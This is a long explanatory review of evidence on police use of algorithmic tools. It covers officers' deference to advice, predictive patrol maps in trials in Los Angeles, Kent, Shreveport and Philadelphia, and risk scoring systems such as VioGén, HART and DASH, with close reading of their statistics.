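The experiment with Dutch officers does not settle whether giving reasons for a recommendation increases trust in it. The officers noticed the reasons, since they rated those recommendations as more detailed, but their trust rose by only an estimated 0.13 points. The data are compatible with effects ranging from a fall of 0.13 to a rise of 0.40 (the 95 percent confidence interval). A rise of 0.40 would be slightly larger than the estimated effect of matching police intuition, so the study was too small to rule out a useful effect. The averages suggest that reasons helped when officers disagreed with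 the advice and made no difference when they already agreed, but this pattern could easily be due to chance (p = .42).

The reasons were also brief and general. An experienced officer already knows that robbers use motorways, so the explanation for A adds nothing. Officers might respond differently to a reason that included a fact they didn't know, such as that a roadside camera had recorded the car near B two minutes earlier. They could then check the fact as well as the conclusion.

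Kahn and colleagues described some advisers as extensively tested and trained, and others as still going through testing and training. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases after advice from a well-tested source and in 4.6 percent after advice from a source still in testing. Whether the source was an AI or a human made little difference (6.5 against 6.1 percent). The young members of the public responded about equally to both descriptions of testing. This suggests that an honest account of a tool's testing may matter more to trained officers than a generic reason for each recommendation, although neither experiment compared the two directly.

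A good explanation should make officers trust correct advice more and wrong advice less, so higher trust is not always an improvement. A study can measure this only if it includes both kinds of advice and the researchers know which is which.

### Stereotypes and a teacher's job

Officers' prior beliefs do not all come from professional experience, and some may be stereotypes about the people they deal with. In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) tested for the influence of such stereotypes in three Dutch experiments about schools. They feared that software might make prejudice worse by giving people a seemingly neutral reason to act on it.

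Participants played members of a school board who had to let one of three new teachers go. They saw a short written assessment of each teacher from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting the teacher's future performance. Some participants were told that an algorithm had produced the score, and others that consultants had. All were told that it was 95 percent accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written assessment, so participants had to decide which source to believe. The scenario was inspired by Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job over an algorithm's score despite a good record.

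In the second and third experiments, the researchers also varied the surname of the lowest-scoring teacher. Some participants saw a typical Dutch name and others saw El Amrani, a common name among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. The table shows the percentage who followed the score by dismissing that teacher. The surname results include only participants of Dutch descent.

| Participants | Score from algorithm | Score from consultants | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
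|---|---|---|---|---|
| 605 members of the public | 11.5 | 11.9 | not tested | not tested |
| 904 members of the public | 10.8 | 9.5 | 8.6 | 12.3 |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8 | 8.6 | 8.3 | 5.0 |

In the two experiments with the public, it made no significant difference whether people thought the score came from an algorithm. About 80 percent dismissed the teacher with the worst written assessment. This is a narrower test of automation bias than Skitka's flying task, which compared people who had a computer aid with people who had none. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm than human experts giving the same advice, but they did not establish that participants were good at resisting bad advice. Most people ignored the score, even though anyone who believed the claim of 95 percent accuracy had a strong reason to follow it.

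The evidence for selective adherence in the second experiment is weak. Participants were more likely to follow a low score for a teacher with a Moroccan name, but the difference was only about 14 extra dismissals among 383 people. It is statistically significant in a one-sided test for an effect in the predicted direction (p = .042), but not in the usual two-sided test (p = .083). Nearly all of the difference came from participants who thought consultants had written the score. They dismissed 12.9 percent of teachers with the Moroccan name and 6.2 percent of those with a Dutch name. Among participants who thought an algorithm had written it, the figures were 11.6 and 10.6 percent. The contrast between these two groups could be due to chance, so it does not show that algorithms protect against prejudice, though it gives little support to the fear that they make it worse.

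The civil servants, by contrast, were less likely to dismiss the teacher with the Moroccan name, and less likely to follow a recommendation from an algorithm than one from consultants. The researchers attribute this mainly to the timing of the survey, which they ran in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk, and officials had wrongly accused families, many with dual nationality, of fraud. Human review had also failed. Employees had checked the flagged cases by hand, yet the Dutch data protection authority found that both the automated selection and the officials' own investigations were discriminatory.

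Some of the answers support this explanation. A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of an algorithm in government. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap between algorithm and consultants shrank to 6.9 against 8.8 percent, which was not statistically significant. These answers help explain the distrust of algorithms, but they are weaker evidence about the surnames. Civil servants may instead have been more anxious to appear unprejudiced, especially on a survey panel with links to the government. Without a similar group from before the scandal, nobody can separate the two explanations. If the researchers are right, publicity about a failure can make officials more careful, though perhaps only while they remember it.

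The survey went to civil servants in several sectors, including the police, but deciding on a teacher's contract is very different from deciding whom to stop. Stereotypes could have a larger effect on the street, where an officer has seconds to judge a stranger and no written assessment to read. The experiments are a reason to look for that effect in policing, but they don't estimate how large it would be.

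### How the force treats its officers

*Contextual determinants of police attitudes toward AI-assisted policing* (2026), by Jian, Sun, Wu and colleagues, reports an experiment in which police officers in Taiwan responded to short hypothetical scenarios. According to Darwin (2026), in the policing research digest *Research Brief*, officers' willingness to accept AI depended on their supervisors' support, what they thought the tool was for, and how fairly they felt their organisation treated its staff. They were more accepting when they believed the tool would support their professional judgment rather than replace it.

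The same digest describes a study of American officers whose body-camera footage was reviewed by AI. Automated emails highlighting their good professionalism scores were associated with greater acceptance of the technology. A force can therefore increase officers' acceptance of a tool without improving its accuracy.

Both studies concern attitudes, and an officer who welcomes a tool may follow its bad advice as readily as its good advice. A force that wins officers over without teaching them when the tool fails could increase over-reliance. In *Will AI tools make better police officers?*, a commentary that draws on unpublished research with English forces, Karanasios (2026) argues that officers need to trust and mistrust AI recommendations at the same time. For example, a detective might investigate a lead from the software but look just as hard for evidence that it is wrong.

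### From one scenario to daily use

Scenario experiments are good at isolating a cause. Because the researchers randomly assigned which Dutch officers saw contrary advice, they could attribute the difference in trust to the advice rather than to differences between the officers. The acceptance rates are a weaker guide to behavior on the job. If officers accept 58 percent of recommendations in an online survey, they could accept 30 percent or 95 percent at work.

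One reason is that officers who use a tool every day learn what to expect from it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that deference could grow as officials gain experience with systems that perform well. Pilots, for example, routinely use dependable equipment, which may help explain why automation bias is well documented among them. Experience can also reduce deference. Participants in Dietvorst's forecasting experiments lost confidence in a model after watching it make mistakes. Police officers may struggle to judge a tool's reliability from experience because they may not find out why a recommendation failed to produce an arrest. If an officer waits at location B and nobody comes, the robbers may have taken the motorway, or they may have hidden in a garage two streets from the cash machine.

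How often the advice is wrong also matters. In the aircraft task, about half of it was wrong. An officer whose tool is wrong once in 200 recommendations has much less practice spotting mistakes and much less reason to look for them. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with aids that are consistently accurate than with aids whose accuracy varies.

Surveys also leave out the pressures of the job. Selten and colleagues point out that officers often work in small teams and have to decide quickly, and that the rules of their force may make advice hard to refuse. They cite research on two similar crime-prediction systems, which found that Dutch officers treated theirs as a "helping hand" while German officers had less freedom to depart from theirs. Researchers watching live facial recognition in use have seen officers defer to alerts in the street,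 which an online questionnaire could easily miss.

Darwin's July 2026 *Research Brief* summarises a British project whose researchers interviewed 25 people from policing, the courts, government and technology companies. Automation bias and the loss of professional skills came up repeatedly as risks. Such interviews can identify where a problem might arise but can't measure how often it does.

More experiments with police are under way. The College of Policing's *AI-assisted risk assessment in investigative contexts* (2026) describes a master's project at Brunel University, due to finish in September 2026, that gives law enforcement and intelligence staff an ambiguous terrorism case. Every suspicious fact has a possible innocent explanation, and most participants also see an AI risk score. The project tests whether the score makes people feel less responsible for the decision. This matters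 because the students in Skitka's study who felt relieved of responsibility made more errors. The target is about 24 people per group, so the project can reliably detect only large differences.

A force could get better evidence by asking its own officers to record their choice before they see the recommendation, as the cadets did, and then record whether they changed it. Where the right answer later became known, the force could count how often officers abandoned a good decision and how often they corrected a bad one. The extra step would take time, so a force might use it for a random sample of cases. It would be impractical during a car chase.

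## Predictions of where crime will happen, and what patrols do with them

Place-based predictive policing uses software to forecast where crime will happen next and mark those places on a map. The sergeant in the theft case has such a map, with a few blocks marked, and a hunch about the bars downtown to help decide where to send two cars. The map can reduce crime only if the forecast is better than what the force already knows, and if officers go to the marked blocks and do something useful there. A trial can disappoint because either condition wasn't met, so it matters whether the officers followed the map.

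### From crime reports to patrol boxes

*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) reports a Los Angeles test of the best-known system of this kind. The software took the date, time, type and address of each reported crime from the police database and placed the crime on a grid of squares 150 metres wide, about the size of a city block. Every morning it estimated a crime rate for each square from the previous 365 days of reports, ranked the squares, and marked the top 20 as patrol boxes. Commanders printed the map and officers received it at roll call.

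The estimated rate λ for a square at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The first term, μ, is the background rate, which reflects lasting features of the place, such as a badly lit car park. The sum adds a temporary boost for each earlier crime in the square, where tᵢ is the time of that crime. The boost is largest straight after the crime and fades at a speed set by ω, while θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime triggers. Statisticians call such a model self-exciting because each event makes further events more likely for a while. Seismologists use the same mathematics for aftershocks. The model suits burglary because burglars often return to a street where they have succeeded.

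The software has no record of which crimes triggered others, so it has to estimate this. It starts with guesses for μ, θ and ω and uses them to calculate the probability that each crime was triggered by an earlier one. It then re-estimates the three numbers from those probabilities, and repeats the two steps until the numbers stop changing much.

Suppose that θ is 0.2, so five crimes trigger one more on average, and that ω is 0.2 per day. Square A has a background rate of 0.05 crimes a day, about 18 a year, but has had no crimes for weeks. Square B has a background rate of only 0.01, but thieves broke into vans there one day ago and three days ago. The first break-in adds 0.04 × e^(−0.2), or 0.033, and the second adds 0.04 × e^(−0.6), or 0.022. B's rate is therefore 0.065, higher than A's 0.05, so the patrol goes there. If no more crimes occur for a week, B's rate falls to 0.023 and A's is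 again the higher. Even at a rate of 0.065, a crime is expected in B only about once in 15 days, so on most days a good forecast marks a place where nothing happens.

In practice, the software's predictions seem to have depended mostly on the background rate. In one Los Angeles division, 97 percent of its boxes were in the same place the next day and 62 percent were still there after 30 days. For boxes that a human analyst chose, the figures were 27 and 3 percent.

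### How patrols can confirm a prediction

The software learns only from recorded crimes, and patrol officers record some of them. Suppose two neighbourhoods, North and South, have the same amount of drug dealing, but by chance police records show 11 offences in North and 10 in South. Each day the force sends its one spare car to the neighbourhood with more recorded offences, and the officers find and record one more. After 30 days the records show 41 offences in North and still 10 in South, because the car has never been to South.

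*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and Neville, 2017) proves mathematically why this happens in a model of such a system, with police returning to the same areas regardless of the true crime rate. In the model, reports from the public weaken the loop but do not remove it. The same happens in the example if residents of each neighbourhood also report one offence a day. After 30 days, North has 71 recorded offences and South has 40. North's share of the records is 64 percent instead of 80, but the car still never visits South.

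The feedback loop does not arise if the software counts only crimes that victims report, and if patrols don't change how often victims report them. Sending more patrols to an area then doesn't raise its recorded total. Burglary and car theft come close to meeting this condition, because the victim usually discovers the crime and phones the police. Drug dealing does not, because neither the buyer nor the seller is likely to call. A force that wants to include offences found by officers can give them less weight in heavily patrolled areas. Ensign and colleagues showed that adjusting the inputs can stop the loop without changing the software.

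Patrols that deter crime lower the count in the places they visit, which is the opposite of what a feedback loop would do. The Los Angeles trial, which covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, offers a small test. In the one division where the researchers could make the comparison, the software's boxes contained 4.7 percent of crimes on days when officers did not have its map and 3.9 percent on days when they did. A feedback loop would have raised the share on days with the map. However, the percentages come from only 46 and 38 crimes, so the drop could be chance.

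Even without a feedback loop, a predicted crime map can also be unfair because the old records behind it were unfair. *The ‘uberization of policing’?* (Sandhu and Fussey, 2020) describes research by Lum and Isaac in Oakland, California, in which predicted crime maps reproduced the racial and ethnic biases in the police data.

### Los Angeles and Kent

Concentrating patrols where crime is common reduces it. In an earlier Philadelphia experiment, foot patrols covered crime hot spots for 16 hours a day, five days a week, and those places had 23 percent less crime than comparable ones. Few forces can sustain that much patrolling. Mohler and colleagues wanted to know whether software could choose places well enough for ordinary patrols to reduce crime in the time they had between calls.

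One part of the study compared the forecasts with those of crime analysts, counting only crimes on days when officers did not have the map being assessed. The test in Kent, in south-east England, lasted 58 days and consisted only of this comparison. Patrols never received its predictions, so it provides no evidence about officers' behaviour or crime reduction.

| Police area | Land inside the boxes | Crimes in the software's boxes | Crimes in the analyst's boxes |
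|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest Division, Los Angeles | 1.3% | 4.7% | 2.1% |
| Maidstone, Kent | 0.11% | 9.8% | 6.8% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 0.12% | 6.8% | 4.0% |

The software did better in all three places, although the Kent analyst spent three to four hours a day studying prolific offenders and recent crimes. Still, at least 90 percent of crimes happened outside the boxes, and any one box was unlikely to contain a crime. In Southwest Division, the software marked 4,680 boxes over 117 days, counting each shift separately, and they contained 46 crimes, or about one for every 100 boxes.

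The field trial ran in three Los Angeles divisions for a total of 510 days. Each day, a division's officers received either the software's boxes or the analyst's, chosen at random. The maps looked identical, and neither officers nor commanders knew about the distinction, so enthusiasm for new technology cannot explain the results. Officers were told to "get in the box" when they had time and could choose their own tactics.

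Officers patrolled the boxes marked on their maps and logged their arrivals and departures on a terminal in the car. The average visit lasted 20 minutes, and visits totaled about ten hours per division per day with either kind of map. But over the whole trial, some patrol units spent nearly 10,000 minutes in the boxes and others spent fewer than 1,000.

The trial's best-known result is that patrols using the software's map reduced crime by 7.4 percent. Mohler and colleagues got this figure by looking at whether days with more patrol time in the boxes had less crime, not by comparing software days with analyst days. On software days, they found about one fewer crime for every 1,000 minutes of patrol in the boxes. At the average amount of patrol, that would mean 4.3 fewer crimes a week out of about 58, compared with no patrols there. On analyst days, the estimated effect was about half as large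 and not statistically significant.

The researchers randomised the maps but not the patrol time. Officers went to the boxes when they were free, which was less likely on days with many crimes to attend. Some of the link between more patrol and less crime could therefore arise because officers have more time to patrol on quiet days. This problem affects software days and analyst days alike, so it doesn't explain why the estimate for software days was larger, but chance could easily have produced the gap between the two estimates.

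In a direct comparison, crime was nearly the same on software days and analyst days. Foothill Division had 346 of the target crimes on its 62 software days and 347 on its 62 analyst days. North Hollywood averaged 8.7 a day with the software and 8.9 with the analyst. The estimates imply a difference of about one crime every three days in each division, which is probably too small for a trial of this size to detect. The trial is good evidence that the software forecast crime better than the analysts did, but much weaker evidence that it prevented more. All five university researchers on the team had ties to PredPol, a company that sells predictive policing services. Two had co-founded it and three sat on its board of advisors.

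### Shreveport

The police in Shreveport, Louisiana, built their own model and tried it for seven months in 2012. Three districts used its maps, while three control districts sent extra patrols to places where property crimes had recently clustered. *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014), by Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood of the American research organisation RAND, found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts that used the maps.

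The forecast may have been partly to blame. The model estimated the chance of a property crime over the next month in cells 400 feet wide, from seven inputs, including recent crimes, calls about disorder, juvenile arrests and the presence of people on probation or parole. Red cells were supposed to have at least a 60 percent chance, but when the department checked the model against crimes in late 2011, only about 25 percent of the cells in its highest category had a crime in a given month. The marked cells also changed little from month to month. RAND's researchers heard officers looking at new maps say they already knew where the hot spots were.

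Officers' use of the maps was a bigger problem for the trial. Commanders were supposed to meet monthly to agree on tactics, but the meetings never took place, and the two area commands each chose their own. One, covering two districts, assigned dedicated teams who looked for people committing minor violations, checked their records, and asked them about thefts in the area. The other looked mainly for truants and drug offences, and also let its officers answer ordinary calls. Patrol time under the programme fell from 1,149 hours in June to 351 in December as staff went on leave or took more attractive overtime.

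In the first command, property crime was 35 percent lower than in its control districts during the first four months. The difference was statistically significant, but it disappeared once patrol hours fell. This suggests that intensive patrols may have worked, but the result cannot separate the effect of the maps from the effect of the extra police work. The officers credited the patrols. The trial covered only six districts, so it could also have missed a real benefit from the maps.

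The Shreveport tactics show how a forecast about a place can affect particular people. A marked cell is not evidence against anyone in it, so officers needed another ground for a stop. One such ground was a local rule against walking in the street where there was a sidewalk. People presumably broke this rule in many parts of the city, but those who did so in a marked cell were more likely to meet an officer looking for a reason to talk to them. From the third month, the police added these encounters to the daily maps, along with recent crimes and calls. Patrols' own records could then influence where the next patrol went, although the analyst tried to avoid sending officers back to places they had just covered.

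### Philadelphia

*The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) compared ways of using a forecast by randomly dividing 20 police districts into four groups. In the first group, officers heard at roll call which areas the software had selected and were asked to pay attention to them when they could. The second group also dedicated a marked police car to those areas, and the third dedicated an unmarked car. The fourth group, the control, had no access to the software. The trial covered property crime for three months in the summer of 2015 and violent crime for three months the following winter.

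The software, HunchLab, combined recent crimes with information such as the locations of schools and bus stops, housing density and the day of the week. It marked three cells, each 500 feet wide, in every district for an eight-hour shift. The researchers deliberately made it less accurate in two ways. They required it to mark three cells even in districts with hardly any crime, and they had it vary its choices slightly at random because officers in another city had complained that returning to the same place was boring.

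Districts with a marked car had 31 percent fewer property crimes than expected in and around the flagged cells. The result was not statistically significant (p = 0.208), and the data are compatible with anything from a 73 percent fall to a 78 percent rise. The project's website, *Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment*, puts the reduction at three crimes per district over three months. If the effect is real, preventing one crime would take a dedicated car about 30 eight-hour shifts. Unmarked cars and roll-call briefings made no clear difference to property crime, and none of the three approaches reduced violent crime.

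Officers only partly followed the forecasts. The police cars had no tracking devices, so researchers rode along on 101 shifts and noted what the officers did in each 15-minute period. During the eight-hour shift, there were only about three and a half hours when at least half of the cars were patrolling the marked areas. Some patrols ended early because the officers made an arrest or the car broke down and the district had no replacement. Nobody measured what officers did after a roll-call briefing, so the briefings may have failed to reduce crime simply because officers carried on as usual.

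Even a perfect result in the trial could not have shown that the forecasts helped, because no district sent a dedicated car to places that an analyst or an experienced officer had picked. Any benefit could have come from having the car rather than from using the software to decide where to send it.

### Officers' objections to the maps

Ratcliffe, Taylor and Fisher (2019), in *Conflicts and congruencies between predictive policing and the patrol officer’s craft*, report that many officers in the Philadelphia ride-alongs considered the task impossible from the start. One told a researcher that "no computer algorithm can interpret real life". Two officers on the evening shift complained that the software had sent them to roughly the same cells three nights in a row although no violent crime had happened there. They also said it had missed a killing one block outside a marked cell and had not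 moved the boundary afterwards, even though they expected retaliation.

Some of this criticism was sound, since retaliatory shootings do happen near earlier ones, but the complaint about the quiet nights was not. In the control districts, the marked cells and the cells around them had 24 violent crimes in 460 district shifts, or about one crime every 19 shifts. An officer should therefore expect three quiet nights in a row when the forecast is working normally. Nobody can judge such a forecast from a week on patrol, and officers who try will usually conclude that it is wrong.

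Officers also resented the burden on their colleagues, because a car assigned to the marked cells was not answering calls elsewhere and the district got no extra car to replace it. One pair cursed the project each time they heard a call they thought they could not attend. The rules allowed them to back up colleagues who asked for help, but not everyone understood this early in the trial. Part of their resistance came from loyalty to other officers, and more accurate predictions would not have changed that.

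Other officers found the maps useful in ways the designers had not emphasised. One who had worked in her district for years was surprised to find herself on streets she had never patrolled. Others said that returning to the same few blocks gave them time to talk to residents.

Elsewhere, police usually objected that the maps were obvious. *The emergence of big data policing* summarises the sociologist Sarah Brayne's study of the Los Angeles police, which drew on observation and 75 interviews with officers, civilian staff and others. A captain told her that patrol officers typically replied that they had worked the area for ten years and already knew where the crime was. Sandhu and Fussey heard similar objections when they interviewed 40 members of four British police organisations in 2017 and 2019. The head of one digital policing unit said "Well, no shit!" of a prediction that shop thefts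 would happen in shopping malls.

A forecast that officers agree with can still be useful if they know where crime happens but don't go there. A British chief inspector told Sandhu and Fussey that officers like to drive on fast main roads towards the city centre, so they miss hot spots on side streets. He was developing a phone app that would direct officers to a hot spot and give them a task, such as a 20-minute foot patrol, which they would accept with a tap. He compared this to how Uber sends jobs to drivers. To overcome resistance, he and a software developer proposed awarding points for visiting hot spots and publishing the scores.

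Some officers said they would switch the software on but rarely follow it, which would satisfy a supervisor who checked only whether they were using it. Others said they would switch it off. Several gave bias as a reason, and one described the feedback loop as "hotspots get hotter". The officers were recruited through senior contacts and were describing what they did or would do, so their accounts can't show how common this behaviour is. But they do show that a force can't assume officers are following a forecast just because the software is running.

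### Analysts between the software and the patrol

Patrol officers may never see the original forecast. In two of the Shreveport districts, a crime analyst attended roll call and helped the lieutenant decide where to send patrols, or decided alone if the lieutenant was away. The analyst weighed the predicted cells against recent activity and where patrols had just been. In the third district, the analyst supplied the same maps but did not usually help decide. Districts with identical software could therefore receive quite different advice, depending on who came to the meeting.

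This filtering can correct a forecast, for instance when the analyst knows that the police have arrested the burglar responsible for a recent cluster. It can also replace the forecast with the analyst's own opinion while the patrol still appears to be following the software. To find out which is happening, a force has to keep both the original ranking and the final list of places, and compare the crimes in each.

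### Forces that stopped using the software

PredPol had outperformed the analyst in Kent's accuracy test. Kent Police then used it on patrol but did not renew the licence, according to an interview that Sandhu and Fussey conducted in 2017. *Infrastructure shortcuts*, written while the European Union was considering an outright ban on predictive policing, notes that some other British and American forces had also stopped using it. Another company, ShotSpotter, took over HunchLab in 2018 and continued it under the name ShotSpotter Missions. A force that gives up such software still has to decide where to send its cars, and it usually uses a map of recent crimes drawn from the same records.

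## Risk scores for suspects and victims

Police also use software to give people risk scores, which may be numbers or categories. They use these scores to decide which victims of domestic abuse need protection, which suspects can be dealt with outside court, and whom to watch. A wrong score can leave a victim without protection or subject someone to years of police attention.

### From answers to a category

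Some scores start from an interview. Police in Spain's Basque Country assess the risk of violence between partners with a form called EPV-R, which a chief inspector explained in AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country*. The form has 20 questions worth up to 48 points. Some answers score one point, while those that predict violence better score up to three. A total above 24 means severe risk, above 18 high and above 10 medium. An officer must ask at least 12 of the questions, including six of the more predictive ones.

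Suppose a woman's answers add up to 17 points, which is medium risk. One more "yes" to a three-point question would make her high risk. If skipped questions add no points, an officer who skips that question because the woman is distressed unintentionally lowers her risk level. A colleague who later sees only the word "medium" can't tell that she was two points below high risk.

Other scores need no interview, because software takes a person's age, arrests and other details from police records and feeds them into a statistical model. With either method, an officer usually confirms or changes the risk category, which influences what the police do.

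### VioGén

Spain has used a national system called VioGén since 2007. When a woman reports violence by a current or former partner, an officer enters the answers to a questionnaire and the software assigns a risk level of negligible, low, medium, high or extreme. The police protection she receives depends on this level. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, describes the calculation as a weighted sum of the answers, with weights fixed in advance.

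Officers can raise the level if they think the software has underestimated the danger, but neither Eticas nor The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) describes a power to lower it. This makes sense if leaving a woman unprotected is the worse mistake, since an officer who doubts her account can't use the override to reduce her protection. Officers keep the software's level in about 95 percent of cases, although The Markup notes that Eticas had limited data.

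The rating can also affect court decisions. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* describes a mother who asked a judge to stop her former partner from seeing their two daughters. The judge refused, partly because the police had rated the risk as low. Seven months later, the father killed both girls.

One judge, however, told the BBC that the VioGén rating was far from the only thing she considered, and that she sometimes made restraining orders for women the system had rated at negligible or low risk. In the same report, *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*, the criminologist Juan José Medina says that no studies have established how the system influences police or courts.

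### Women killed after a low rating

At least 247 women had been killed by current or former partners since 2007 after VioGén assessed their risk, according to a New York Times investigation reprinted in The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). One was Lobna Hemid, whose husband murdered her after VioGén rated her risk as low, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 747*. A judicial review examined 98 of the killings, which took place between 2010 and 2022 according to the Berkeley Journal of Criminal Law. VioGén had rated 55 of those women at negligible or low risk.

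Despite these figures, the ratings seem to have had some value. Only 17 percent of the 92,000 active cases in 2024 were rated above the two lowest levels, but 44 percent of the women in the review had ratings that high. Relative to the number of cases, killings were therefore about four times as common at the higher levels. This comparison is rough, because the deaths happened over 13 years and ratings change over time. Protection may also have saved some women with high ratings, which would make the software look less accurate than it was.

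A rating can thus be informative even if most deaths occur among women with lower ratings. Killings are rare at every level, but the lower levels contain so many women that a small risk to each adds up to a large number of deaths. A force can't prevent most killings by concentrating only on the highest-rated cases.

The names of the levels may also mislead. According to interior ministry figures, about 8 percent of women rated at negligible risk and 14 percent of those rated at low risk reported further harm. The software ranked the two groups correctly, but few people would call a one-in-12 risk negligible.

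Juan José López-Ossorio, a professor who has published research on the system, told ABC News that risk changes over time and that all the institutions involved need to improve, not just the assessment tool. A low rating could be reasonable when an officer assigns it and wrong a month later. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but also a reason to reassess women with low ratings often.

AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* found that hardly anyone thought Spain would be better off without VioGén. Medina told The Markup that the published research on the tool was fairly positive, although critics object that the researchers work on it with the government. Gemma Galdon, the head of Eticas, argued that without independent audits, the ministry can't confidently dismiss a killing that follows a low score as an isolated case.

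### What a 5 percent override rate means

Eticas concluded that VioGén, in effect, makes the decision, because officers accept 95 percent of its ratings. But officers would also accept most of the ratings if they checked every case carefully and found that the software was usually right.

Suppose four forces each rate 1,000 cases, and officers in each force change 50 of the ratings. A rating is wrong here if a careful assessor who knew all the facts would have chosen a different risk level.

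| Force | Wrong ratings from the software | Wrong ratings that officers corrected | Right ratings that officers made wrong | Wrong ratings after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 50 | 5 | 45 | 90 |
| C | 300 | 50 | 0 | 250 |
| D | 10 | 10 | 40 | 40 |

All four forces have an override rate of 5 percent. Force A's officers catch every error, while force B's would have got better results by accepting every rating. In force C, every override is correct, but the officers accept 250 wrong ratings, so they rely on the software too much. Force D's software is so accurate that overriding 5 percent of its ratings is too much.

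Two other things complicate the Spanish figure. If officers can't lower a rating, those who think it is too high have to accept it and are counted as agreeing. Officers also enter the answers themselves, so one who is sure that a woman is in danger may choose the higher-risk option when an answer is unclear, and then has no need to override the rating.

Overrides are hard to judge from later events. If an officer raises a woman's risk rating and the extra protection prevents an attack, the override looks unnecessary. Researchers studying the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County could judge overrides only because a technical fault had made some scores wrong. Another method is to have officers record their own forecasts before they see the software's, as a police force in the north of England did.

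### HART

After an arrest in England and Wales, a custody officer decides whether to release the suspect on bail, hold them, prosecute them or deal with the case out of court. Durham Constabulary and the University of Cambridge built the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) to inform this decision. *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018) explains that suspects at moderate risk could join Checkpoint, a programme intended to reduce reoffending without a prosecution. Someone wrongly forecast to be at high risk could therefore lose the chance to stay out of court.

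HART put suspects into three categories based on the offences it predicted they would commit in the next two years. High risk meant a serious offence, such as robbery, a sexual offence or attempted murder. Moderate risk meant only less serious offences, and low risk meant none. *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers* (Urwin, 2016), a master's thesis on HART's accuracy, lists the model's 34 inputs, which included age, sex, postcode, previous offences and the number of intelligence reports about the suspect. The model counted these reports regardless of quality, so a false rumour counted as much as a reliable tip. The European Union has since banned predictions of offending based solely on profiling a person.

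The model was a random forest, which combined the results of 509 decision trees. Each tree sorted suspects through a series of yes-or-no questions learned from a random part of the data, which consisted of about 104,000 custody records from 2008 to 2012. Each tree then voted for a risk category, and the category with the most votes became the forecast. One suspect received 198 votes for low risk, 196 for moderate and 115 for high, so the forecast was low risk by a margin of two votes.

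Police later arrested this suspect for arson with intent to endanger life and grievous bodily harm, so the forecast counted as one of HART's worst errors, but a court found the suspect not guilty. In another such error, police arrested a suspect for rape and then took no further action. Urwin's accuracy figures therefore depend on whom the police arrested, not only on who committed a crime.

The designers thought it was worse to give a low-risk rating to a suspect who went on to commit a serious offence than to give a high-risk rating to one who did nothing. They built the model to make the first mistake rare, accepting more false alarms as a result. Urwin tested it on 14,882 custody records from 2013 that the designers had not used to build it. The table shows what happened within two years.

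| HART's forecast | Serious offence | Only less serious offences | No offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 33.8% | 54.1% | 12.1% |
| Moderate risk | 9.6% | 63.8% | 26.6% |
| Low risk | 2.4% | 19.0% | 78.6% |

Overall, 62.8 percent of forecasts were correct. Calling everyone a moderate risk would have been correct 48.4 percent of the time.

BBC's *Durham Police AI to help with custody decisions* reported higher accuracy, 98 percent for forecasts of low risk and 88 percent for forecasts of high risk. These numbers match the table only if a low-risk forecast counts as accurate whenever the suspect committed no serious offence, and a high-risk forecast whenever the suspect committed any offence at all. Low-risk forecasts were 79 percent accurate and high-risk forecasts 34 percent accurate by HART's own definitions. A custody officer who believed the 88 percent figure would greatly overestimate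 the danger from a suspect in the highest category.

For seven weeks in 2016, custody officers made their own forecasts without seeing HART's. In the 888 cases that Urwin could compare, the officers' forecasts matched HART's 56 percent of the time. If the officers had used each category equally often but assigned suspects at random, about 45 percent would have matched. Officers rated 6 percent of suspects as high risk, compared with 15 percent for HART. Officers also forecast high risk in only about one in ten of the cases where HART did.

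Officers may have had good reasons to disagree with HART. It used only Durham's own records, while officers could also look up national databases. Urwin examined nine cases closely and found that in five, the Police National Computer held warnings, such as those about violence or mental health, that HART could not take into account. However, Oswald and colleagues report that officers seemed uneasy about forecasting high or low risk and mostly chose moderate.

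A later comparison followed suspects for two years after their arrest. Thompson (2022) reports in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* that HART was right 53.8 percent of the time and custody officers 52.2 percent. The gap was wider for low-risk forecasts, of which HART got 78.8 percent right and officers 66.5 percent. Durham stopped using the tool in September 2020 because of the resources needed to keep it updated and to meet ethical and legal requirements. An overall gain of 1.6 percentage points did little to justify those resources. Scoring suspects has continued elsewhere. Karanasios reports that Avon and Somerset Police use software to monitor the likelihood of reoffending.

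### The DASH checklist and machine learning

Durham's officers nearly matched a model at predicting reoffending in general. Officers have done much worse at predicting serious violence between partners, which is rarer. Most British forces have used a checklist called DASH to assess this risk. An officer asks the victim 27 questions, such as whether she is very frightened, and then grades the risk as standard, medium or high. Guidance suggests a high grade for 14 or more "yes" answers, but the officer decides. If the grade is high, several agencies can meet to plan the victim's protection.

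*Dashing Hopes?* (Turner, Medina and Brown, 2019) examined 41,570 cases of domestic abuse between partners in one large force. Officers graded 3.7 percent of the cases as high risk, and 5.6 percent of the victims suffered serious harm that came to police attention within a year. The officers' predictions were "little better than random". Grading also varied greatly between forces. Inspectors found that ten of 28 forces graded fewer than 10 percent of cases as high risk, while three graded more than 80 percent as high risk.

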